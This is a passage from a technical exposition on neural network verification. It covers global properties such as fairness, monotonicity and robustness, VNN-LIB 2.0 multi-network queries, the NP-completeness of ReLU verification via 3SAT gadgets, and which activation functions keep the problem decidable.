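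Adding a second copy of a network squares the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. An aircraft network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and two copies have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

Some verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a condition on the sign of one output. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) fits these properties into that form by adding two small hand-built networks. The first generates the pair of inputs, and the second combines the outputs into a number that is negative exactly when the property fails. For the 4δ claim, the first network takes x and a shift between −δ and δ for each coordinate, adds them and clips the result to the box. The second computes 4δ − |y − y'|. The clipping takes four ReLUs and the absolute value takes one, so the query grows from four ReLUs to nine. The paper leaves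 experiments to future work.

### Monotonicity and fairness

The output of N never decreases when x1 increases, since the coefficients of x1 in the four formulas (3, 2, 1 and 0) are all nonnegative. The query with x2 = x2', x1 ≤ x1' and y > y' is therefore unsatisfiable. N is not monotone in x2, since raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1 when x1 = 1, but raising x2 from 0.5 to 1 increases the output from 0 to 0.5 when x1 = 0.5.

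Monotonicity in x1 requires the equation x2 = x2', which is easy to forget. Boetius and Leue define monotonicity by comparing all pairs of inputs in which coordinate i is at least as large in the second as in the first, but they do not require the other coordinates to be equal. This condition is much stronger than monotonicity because it applies in both orders to any two inputs that agree on coordinate i. Their outputs must then be equal, so the network must ignore every other coordinate. N would fail this condition for x1 because its output falls from 1 at (0.5, 0) to 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6). Using the same variables for the other coordinates in both copies of the network fixes the definition.

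For fairness, suppose x2 is a sensitive attribute with the values 0 and 1, and the model grants a loan if the output is at least 0.8. One copy of the network gets x2 = 0 and the other gets x2' = 1, with x1 = x1'. No ReLU input changes sign for x1 between 0 and 1, so only one joint activation pattern matters, with outputs 2·x1 and x1. At x1 = 0.5, the output is 1 for x2 = 0 and 0.5 for x2 = 1, so only the applicant with x2 = 0 gets the loan. The copies now have different roles, so a full check must cover both a loan only for x2 = 0 and a loan only for x2 = 1.

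Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network per attribute value, so an attribute with five values needs five copies. If no input produces a tie between classes, it is enough to compare the first value with each of the others, which takes four queries with two copies each.

Boetius and Leue call this fairness criterion overly simplistic, because a network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it automatically. Such a network can still treat groups differently if other inputs, such as a postcode, correlate with the attribute.

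### Equivalence with a smaller network

An equivalence query compares two different networks on the same input. Bollig motivates such queries by noting that a much smaller network can safely replace the original if both assign the same class to each input in the region.

The three-class classifier with scores A = 1.2, B = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) and C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) allows such a replacement. C never exceeds 1 on the box, so it is always below A, and replacing it with the constant 0 removes one of the two ReLUs without changing any predicted class. The query comparing the original and simplified networks has three ReLUs and eight joint on/off patterns. Only four patterns remain because both networks contain ReLU(x1 − x2) with the same input, so these two ReLUs are always on or off together.

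At (1, 1), the score for C is 1 in the original network and 0 in the smaller one, so a requirement that all scores stay within 0.5 of the original would fail. The proof also applies only inside the box. At (1.5, 1.5), which is outside it, the original has C = 2 and chooses C, while the smaller network chooses A.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Global robustness extends local robustness to all inputs, and only a classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies it, no matter how small δ is. Suppose a classifier assigns different classes to two inputs p and q in the box. The straight line from p to q can be divided into steps of at most δ per coordinate. The class must differ between the two ends of at least one step, and those two ends are a counterexample.

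In the example, A and B tie at (0.8, 0.2). For δ = 0.1, the inputs (0.75, 0.2) and (0.85, 0.2) form a counterexample, because B scores 1.1 at the first and 1.3 at the second. For a smaller δ, a pair closer to the tie is a counterexample.

The argument holds only if the whole line lies in the region. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier methods that divide the inputs by categorical features, such as job type, and compare only inputs within the same part. Within each part, continuous features still cannot change the class. Athavale and colleagues say this restricts the methods to fairness.

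Fairness has the same problem if the definition also lets the non-sensitive inputs differ by a small amount. Changing the sensitive attribute and then changing it back would allow a small step in the other inputs without a change of class, and many such steps cross the whole region. The problem does not arise if all other inputs must be equal.

Limiting the change in the scores instead of the class, as in the 4δ claim, also avoids the problem at the decision boundary. Boetius and Leue take this definition from a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that users want a classifier's decision to stay the same, which this definition does not capture.

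### Confidence thresholds

Athavale and colleagues still require close inputs x and x' to get the same class, but only if the network's confidence at x, meaning its highest softmax probability, is above a threshold κ. Close inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can then get different classes as long as the network has low confidence in both.

A confidence threshold puts softmax back into the query. With two classes, the threshold is a linear condition on the logits, but with more classes it is curved. Athavale and colleagues therefore calculate the confidence as if every rival class had the logit of the strongest rival, and approximate the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments, accurate to 0.005. The first step can greatly underestimate the confidence. If one of ten classes leads its strongest rival by ln 3 and the other eight are far behind, its true probability is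 about 75 per cent, but the approximation gives about 25 per cent. The method is sound because its guarantee holds for a threshold raised by the largest possible error, which is 0.01 for two classes, about 0.18 for three and 0.51 for ten.

The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. A credit-risk network had counterexamples to robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and was proved robust at thresholds above 0.75. Three other networks passed at every threshold above 0.5. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes hardly any inputs. By the argument with steps along a line, the continuous inputs of a network that passes at such a threshold can hardly change the predicted class.

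For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the fairness query for ethnicity had a counterexample even at a confidence threshold of 0.99. At 0.999, the verifier reported a proof after almost three hours. If this threshold applies to the approximate confidence, the theorem guarantees fairness only for inputs whose true probability exceeds 1.009, and no input meets that condition.

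Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by how far the winning class's score exceeds the next-best score, which keeps the query linear for any number of classes. They search for the smallest threshold at which the classifier is robust, which is an optimization query over two copies of the network. In the example, if each input coordinate can change by up to 0.1, B can rise by at most 0.4, so an input where A leads by more than 0.4 keeps its class. At (0.7, 0.3), A leads by exactly 0.4, and changing the input to (0.8, 0.2) produces a tie.

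If a tie counts as a violation, as it does in their definition, the classifier is robust at every threshold above 0.4 but not at 0.4, so there is no smallest threshold. The number to compute is the largest lead that a permitted change can destroy, which is 0.4. Requiring a lead strictly above the threshold would fix the definition, and 0.4 would then be the smallest threshold.

Their verifier, VHAGaR, also handles changes such as altered brightness, shifts and covered patches, by computing x' from x and a few parameters. With a three-hour limit, the gap between its lower and upper bounds on the threshold averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. As with other margins, thresholds of different networks are not directly comparable.

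### Letting the network abstain

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an extra class, ⊥, that the network outputs when it declines to answer. Two nearby inputs must then get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them.

The construction uses a limit Ki on how fast each score yi can change. If class j has the highest score, the score of ⊥ is the largest value of yi + (Ki + Kj)·r over the other classes i, where r is a radius. The term (Ki + Kj)·r is the most that class i can gain on class j within distance r. If j still scores higher than ⊥, no input within that distance can change the class.

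For the classifier above, the limits are 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate. With r = 0.05, the network outputs A only if B is below 1.0, and B only if B is above 1.4. It abstains on the strip where x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 8 per cent of the box. Two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate can't lie on opposite sides of the strip, because x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.2.

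The radius is half of the guaranteed distance because the midpoint of two inputs 0.1 apart is within 0.05 of both. If the network answers at both inputs, both have the same class as the midpoint, and therefore as each other. The guarantee holds without any search as long as the limits Ki are correct. If the limits are too large, the guarantee still holds, but the network abstains more often.

A network that always abstains is globally robust, and so is any classifier if the confidence threshold is so high that no input reaches it. A proof of global robustness is informative only when reported with the share of realistic inputs that the network answers or that pass the threshold.

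### Declaring several networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues explain that users worked around this by merging several ONNX model files into one before verification. A merged file does not show that it contains copies of the same network, so the solver cannot transfer bounds from one copy to another. The merged file also differs from the deployed files.

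VNN-LIB 2.0, published in May 2026, allows several network declarations in a query. The statement `equal-to` declares that two of them use the same model file. After the version line, the query for N with δ = 0.1 is:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network N_copy
  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

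(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0,0] 0.0) (<= U[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0,1] 0.0) (<= U[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0,0] U[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[0,1] U[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,1] X[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.4))
```

The statement `isomorphic-to` covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The tensor shapes must match, but the number types may differ, so the statement also covers a lower-precision version of a network. A replacement with fewer neurons needs an ordinary declaration without either statement. Each network has its own declared input, so an equivalence query must assert that the inputs are equal, entry by entry.

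A third addition, `declare-hidden`, names a value inside the network so that assertions can refer to it. For N, a query could require the second ReLU's output to be positive and the final output to exceed 1.9. Roy and colleagues mention using it for attention and for the encodings between two halves of a network. Solvers do not have to support all of these additions, and a solver can report that it accepts only single-network queries.

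### When copies are not enough

We can use two copies of a network to express the property that it never maps different inputs to the same output. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) violate this property for N because both give 0.

The property that every output in some range is reachable has a different form. For N on the box, it could be:

for every y from 0 to 2, there is an x in the box with N(x) = y

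Its negation is "there is a y such that every x in the box gives N(x) ≠ y", which still contains a "for every". A solver that finds a candidate y would also have to prove that no input in the box produces it, which is itself an unsatisfiability question. Isac and colleagues define a verification query as a formula with only "there exists" quantifiers, so this property is not a single query. Adding more copies of the network does not help, because a fixed number of copies checks only that many inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express the property either, since its assertions have no quantifiers.

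The property is still decidable for ReLU networks. Bollig's translation turns any such formula into linear real arithmetic, which allows quantifiers in any order. For a network with one output, the activation patterns also give a direct method. Within one pattern, the outputs form an interval, and two linear programs find its ends:

| Pattern | Outputs on the box |
|---|---|
| Both on | 0 to 2 |
| Only the first on | 0 to 2 |
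| Only the second on | 0 to 1 |
| Both off | 0 |

Together the intervals cover the range from 0 to 2, so the property is true. It would be false for the range from 0 to 2.1. With several outputs, each pattern produces a polytope instead of an interval, and the verifier must check whether the polytopes together cover the target set.

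## How hard the decision problem is in the worst case

Checking every activation pattern takes exponential time, and there are reasons from complexity theory to think that no method avoids this on every query. In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input. For a verification query, that length is the number of digits needed to write down the network, the input region and the output condition.

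NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

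Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether a query on a ReLU network is satisfiable is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but both halves of their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired these gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

### The activation pattern as a certificate

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is in NP by using the activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU, as the certificate. The checker solves only the linear program for that pattern. As in the procedure that lists every pattern, the query is satisfiable exactly when some pattern passes this check. For example, the bits "on, on" certify that N can exceed 1.8 on the box.

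If the input or output condition contains an "or", the certificate also records which alternative to use, as Sälzer and Lange note in the extended 2022 version of their paper.

Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate. The checker would run the network on it and test the output, which takes few arithmetic operations. But a certificate must also be short, and they gave no reason why a satisfiable query should have a solution with few digits. Some short systems of constraints have only very long solutions. For example, if x1 = 1/2 and each later variable is the square of the one before, then after 20 squarings the value is 1 divided by 2 to the power 1,048,576, which has more than a million binary digits.

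Bollig measures the size of a rational number by the binary digits of its numerator and denominator, and every satisfiable linear program has a solution that is short by this measure. As in the argument for rational counterexamples, a system of equations determines such a solution. If there are k equations whose coefficients are whole numbers of at most b binary digits, Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a quotient of two determinants, each with at most about k·(b + log₂ k) binary digits. For example, if 20 layers each multiply a single input by 3, the only input with output 1 is 1/3²⁰, whose denominator has 32 binary digits.

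The input therefore does work as a certificate, but proving this requires the linear program. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues repaired the other half of the proof in their extended version but left this gap open.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

The other half shows that the problem is NP-hard by translating 3SAT into verification queries. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Because 3SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time translation makes verification NP-hard too.

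Katz and colleagues represent "true" by 1 and "false" by 0 and build the network from small parts called gadgets:

| Gadget | Formula | Output when every input is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| or | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) | 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| and | y1 + … + ym | m only if all m inputs are 1 |

The ReLU in the "or" gadget caps the output at 1. Without it, a clause with three true entries would contribute 3 to the sum and could make up for a false clause elsewhere.

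Take the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)". Inserting the "not" gadgets and simplifying gives the output

y = 2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

| a, b, c | ReLU outputs | y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | false: the clause "a or b or c" fails |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | false: the clause "not a or not b or c" fails |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | true |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | true |

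If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the query y = 2 is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. But a query's inputs range over real numbers, and any conjunction of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 for an input also allows 1/2. The input (1/2, 1/2, 0) also gives y = 2.

Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 can change the answer. The formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)" is false for both a = 0 and a = 1. Its network computes 2 − ReLU(1 − 3a) − ReLU(3a − 2), which equals 2 at a = 1/2. An output of 2 would normally mean that both clauses are satisfied.

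The network therefore needs another gadget, called bool, that accepts only the codes for true and false. Katz and colleagues chose a small number ε and required the value of

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that this would keep x within ε of 0 or 1. However, the expression equals ε at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere between them, so every x from 0 to 1 passes. With ε = 0.01, the gadget gives 0 at a = 1/2, and the query for the unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable.

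Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and require it to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance of x from 1/2, so the result is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At a = 1/2 it is −1/2, which rules out the false solution. With one such gadget per variable, the query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. The translation is short, since a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs.

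### Proving that a property holds

A property holds when the answer to its violation query is "no." Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. When the question is whether a property holds, the certificate for "no" is a counterexample.

An algorithm that decides whether a counterexample exists also decides whether the property holds, by reversing its answer, so neither question takes longer to decide. They differ in the evidence a verifier can give for its answer. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof that an efficient algorithm could check, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers think is false. A better proof format can shorten many of Marabou's large proof trees, but if NP and coNP differ, no efficiently checkable format keeps all proofs short.

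Sälzer and Lange leave open how hard it is to decide properties that alternate "for every" and "there is". One such property is that a network with one output reaches every real number. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use the fact that this holds exactly when the same network without its biases gives a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. Checking this takes two ordinary queries over all real inputs, although each can be hard.

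### How simple a hard network can be

Sälzer and Lange also prove that queries stay NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They merge the gadgets into

y = |x1 − 1/2| + … + |xn − 1/2| − p1 − … − pm

on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. Each p is the ReLU from the "or" gadget of one clause, so it is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output condition is y = n/2.

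Each absolute value reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when its input is 0 or 1, and the clause terms can only lower the sum. So the output is n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the formula with a, b and c, the output is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0), and 0.5 at both (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at most n/2 − 1/3. Let S be the sum of the inputs' distances from the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the absolute values add up to n/2 − S. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. Before rounding, each of that clause's three entries was at most S, so the clause's ReLU was at least 1 − 3S. The output is then at most n/2 − S − max(0, 1 − 3S), which is largest at S = 1/3. The property "the output is at most n/2 − 1/3" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so even proving an upper limit on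 a single output is coNP-hard.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's network settles it for the box. The 2024 paper also proves a stronger result. For any fixed t and any fixed region that contains an open set, however small, proving that the output never exceeds t is coNP-hard. Shrinking the region therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, since the output of a network with large weights can change just as much inside a small region.

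Positive output weights do not make the problem easy either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network that adds ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) for every connected pair of nodes in a graph. Its largest output on the box is the largest number of connections that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, which is 2 for a triangle. Finding this number for a general graph is NP-hard. Like N, the network reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, but with 100 inputs the box has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ corners.

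For the same networks, checking a *lower* limit on the output takes one linear program, which replaces each h = ReLU(z) with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and minimizes the output. Because all output weights are positive, minimizing pushes each h down to ReLU(z), so the result is exact.

The constructions from 3SAT use the numbers −1, 0, 1/2 and 1 as weights and biases, a combination that a trained network might never contain. In a separate theorem, Sälzer and Lange show that any one negative value −c, zero and any one positive value d are enough. They represent "true" by 1/c and "false" by −d/c², because the gadget

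d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x)

is 0 only at these two inputs. For c = d = 1 it is 1 − |x|, with zeros at 1 and −1. These networks have eight layers and several outputs, so the theorem does not cover networks that also have a single hidden layer.

The decision problem remains NP-hard even if every ReLU has at most one nonzero incoming weight, provided that the network also contains identity neurons. In the reduction from SAT, the ReLUs only force inputs to be 0 or 1, and the output condition requires at least one true literal in each clause.

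### Number of ReLUs, inputs, layers and neurons per layer

Queries with no ReLUs, or with a fixed maximum number of them, take polynomial time because the number of activation patterns is bounded by a constant. Queries also take polynomial time if the number of ReLUs grows no faster than the logarithm of the query's length.

The case without ReLUs is easy only because the weights are fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose weights may vary within a tolerance. The constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown values, and verifying even identity networks becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds for arbitrarily tight tolerances.

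The translation from 3SAT uses one input per logical variable, so it does not show whether a network with few inputs is hard to verify. For a network with d inputs and H hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is nᴴᵈ times a polynomial. It builds the activation regions layer by layer, discards the empty ones and solves linear programs on the rest. The running time is polynomial if d and H are fixed.

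The exponent can still be large. It is 30 for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers, so doubling the number of ReLUs per layer multiplies the bound by more than a billion. A better algorithm would confine the effect of d to a factor that does not depend on the size of the network. Froese and colleagues show that this is unlikely even for one hidden layer. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables in the worst case. Under this assumption, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d at any fixed depth.

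The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, whose value is the number of the selected node of that colour. Each ReLU in the only hidden layer receives a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the sum of two selected nodes' numbers must be enough to determine whether they are connected. The node numbers therefore come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 would fail because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k connected nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not. For three colours, these values are 6 and at most 5.

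If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. Applying the hat function g repeatedly produces a zigzag, which shows how many cases a single input can create.

In the preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that verification remains NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer and convex input regions inside [0,1]⁴. Their networks simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer whose memory is a tape of zeros and ones. They encode the whole tape as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. For example, the tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64.

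Numbers that start with the digit 1 then lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, the first digit can be computed with two ReLUs, since 3·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 3·ReLU(x − 5/6) is 0 when the first digit is 1 and 1 when it is 3.

A convex region with more than one valid code also contains numbers that encode no tape. The bool gadget solves the same problem for 3SAT. Bournez and colleagues use a fourth number as a flag that rises above 0 when the simulation reads an invalid digit and then stays above 0. The output condition requires the flag to be 0.

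A query can also apply the same four-neuron network repeatedly, as when a network controls a machine step by step. If the query gives the maximum number of steps in unary, as a string of that many ones, the problem is NP-complete. If it gives the number in binary, so that a million steps take 20 digits, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long certificates. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

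| Restriction on the ReLU network | Deciding whether a query is satisfiable |
|---|---|
| No ReLUs, or a fixed maximum number of them | polynomial time |
| Fixed number of inputs and fixed depth | polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both |
| One hidden layer and one output, any number of inputs | NP-complete |
| One input, any depth | NP-complete |
| Four neurons per layer, any depth | NP-complete |

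### Worst case and trained networks

NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of queries, and the hard queries in that family can be very unusual. It does not predict the time needed to verify one property of one trained network, which depends largely on how many ReLUs can change state within the input region and on how large the margin is. If bounds show that only ten of a network's million ReLUs can change state, at most 1,024 linear programs settle the query. By contrast, a difficult formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses translates into a network with only 600 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues compare verification to solving logical formulas, where solvers often perform reasonably well although the problem is NP-complete.

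The hardness of verification does not appear to depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights, which training would almost never produce. Soltanalian lets an adversary choose a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to each, and rounds the results. He proves that if some sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, efficient randomized algorithms could solve all problems in NP. Most researchers consider this as unlikely as P = NP.

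His proof again translates 3SAT, using one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. Each true clause adds 1/3 to the largest output and each false one adds nothing. He uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, and the two kinds are still NP-hard to tell apart. With m clauses, the largest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3·m otherwise. This gap and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise's effect is smaller, so for formulas with at least 64 clauses it changes the verdict with probability below 0.04 per cent.

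The theorem applies to networks that an adversary chooses before the noise is added. Soltanalian says he is not claiming that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise cannot help a particular verifier.

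## Which activation functions leave the problem decidable

A sound and complete verifier exists for ReLU networks, although NP-hardness limits how fast it can be. Whether one exists for other activation functions depends on the arithmetic in the constraints, and for some of them nobody knows.

A *theory*, as logicians use the word here, is the set of all true statements about the real numbers that one can write with a given list of operations. A verification query is a statement of the form "there are values that meet all these constraints", so a decidable theory settles every query that one can write in it. Each row of this table adds an operation to the row above:

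| Operations | Networks and regions that use them | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| addition, comparison, multiplication by fixed rational numbers | ReLU, max pooling and other piecewise-linear layers; boxes, polytopes and L1 balls | yes |
| multiplication of variables | polynomial activations, layer normalization, attention with sparsemax; L2 balls | yes |
| the exponential function | sigmoid, tanh, softmax | open; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
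| the sine function, with no limit on its input | sine activations on unbounded regions | no |

### Linear arithmetic

The first row is linear real arithmetic. Bollig's automata decide the whole theory, not only queries. They read the binary digits of all variables in parallel, with one track per variable and the binary points aligned.

To check a + b = s, an automaton reads one digit of each number at a time, from left to right. Its state only needs to record whether the digits still to come must supply a carry. At each position, the digits have to satisfy

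digit of a + digit of b + carry from the right = digit of s + 2 · carry to the left

In binary, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 is 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. After the point, 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 + 2·1, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Before the point, adding that carry gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 + 0. Multiplication by a fixed number reduces to repeated addition. Some numbers have two binary expansions, such as 110.1000… and 110.0111… for 6.5, and the automata have to accept both.

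Logical connectives become operations on automata. "Or" becomes the union of two automata, and "not" becomes the complement. "There is an x" corresponds to deleting the track for x, which leaves an automaton that accepts the other tracks if some digits for x would have made the original automaton accept. If every variable in a statement has a quantifier, the final automaton has no tracks, and the statement is true exactly when that automaton accepts something.

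Deleting tracks and taking complements can together make the automata exponentially larger. Bollig cites a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of the smallest automata of a suitable kind and notes that such methods may still run well in practice.

The method also handles the condition "x is a whole number", since an automaton can check that the digits after the point are all 0 or all 1. Queries on ReLU networks therefore stay decidable even with whole-number inputs of unlimited size. The method fails for a·b = c with three variables, because no finite automaton can keep track of the carries. Kurt Gödel's work established that the theory of whole numbers with both addition and multiplication is undecidable. Pixel values from 0 to 255 cause no such difficulty, because there are finitely many of them.

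### Multiplication

Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable. His method, quantifier elimination, replaces a statement about "some x" with an equivalent one that does not mention x.

If we replace both ReLUs in N with the square function, the output is 2(x1 − x2)² + (x1 + x2 − 1)², which equals 3x1² − 2x1 + 1 when x2 = 0. By the quadratic formula, "some real x1 gives the output c" is equivalent to 12c − 8 ≥ 0, or c ≥ 2/3. Tarski showed that we can always eliminate variables this way, even from systems of polynomial inequalities of any degree. Eliminating all of them leaves only comparisons between fixed numbers.

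Multiplication can make solutions harder to represent and verification slower. In the same example, the output on the line x2 = 0 within the box is 1.5 only at x1 = (2 + √10)/6, or about 0.86. Because this number is irrational, a verifier cannot return it as a fraction and has to describe it by an equation. The running time of Tarski's algorithm grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, though later algorithms need only doubly exponential time.

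### The exponential function

The sigmoid function is σ(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Using sigmoids in N instead of ReLUs gives

S(x1, x2) = 2·σ(x1 − x2) + σ(x1 + x2 − 1)

On the box, S increases with x1, and for x1 = 1 it decreases with x2. Its largest value is therefore 2·σ(1) + 1/2, or about 1.962, at (1, 0). The equation h·(exp(z) + 1) = exp(z) encodes a sigmoid neuron. The same encoding works for tanh, since tanh(z) = 2·σ(2z) − 1.

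Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function have a decidable theory. The question is still open, but Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) applied this result to neural networks by showing how to write any query on a sigmoid network with rational weights in this theory.

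Schanuel's conjecture is that if numbers z1, …, zn are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z1, …, zn, exp(z1), …, exp(zn) are algebraically independent. Linear independence means that no sum of the numbers with rational coefficients is 0 unless every coefficient is 0. Algebraic independence means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 when evaluated at the numbers. For n = 1 and z1 = 1, the two numbers are 1 and e. Since 1 is rational, the conjecture implies that e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, which Charles Hermite proved in 1873.

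A query with a single input point shows why verification depends on such facts. Suppose a two-layer network outputs σ(σ(1)), which is about 0.675, and the property is that the output is at most a rational number c. A verifier can compute more and more digits of the output until they distinguish it from c, but it will run forever if the two are exactly equal.

Schanuel's conjecture implies that σ(σ(1)) is irrational, so it cannot equal a rational threshold. If it were rational, then σ(1) = e/(1 + e) would be the logarithm of a rational number q. The conjecture, applied to 1 and ln q, implies that e and ln q are algebraically independent, which contradicts ln q = e/(1 + e). Queries over whole regions raise the same difficulty when the smallest margin might be exactly zero.

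### Building a logarithm from neurons

Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable exactly when the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is. Whether that theory is decidable is an open question, so the decidability of verifying these networks is open too. NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

One direction follows from translating each neuron into the theory. Sigmoid and tanh become equations with exponentials, as above, and an NLReLU neuron with input z and output f becomes exp(f) = ReLU(z) + 1. An algorithm that decides the theory would then decide every verification query.

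For the other direction, suppose that a sound and complete verifier for these networks exists. It has to decide arbitrary statements with multiplication and exponentials, although its own constraints contain only linear arithmetic and the activation functions. The proof has four steps:

1. **Restrict the statements.** Wilkie had proved that every statement in the theory has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds it. They therefore use the function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of exp. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that an algorithm for the theory with e(x) yields one for the theory with exp, and that for e(x) one can compute the equivalent statement.
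2. **Build the logarithm.** For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x. For x between 0 and 1, ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).
3. **Build multiplication.** For positive a and b, c = a·b exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c. Separate cases cover zero and negative numbers.
4. **Build e(x).** The value y = e(x) satisfies ln y · (x² + 1) = 1, which takes one logarithm and two multiplications.

A query can express the inverse functions in the second step with ordinary neurons by fixing a neuron's output and leaving its input unknown. The constraint σ(a) = x then forces a to be σ⁻¹(x). For x = 1/2, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, and their sum is −0.6931, which is ln(1/2).

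Bollig gives a version of the theorem for specifications with arbitrary quantifiers. This lets him translate exp directly rather than through e(x), but his result concerns a larger class of questions than single queries.

### Sigmoids without NLReLU

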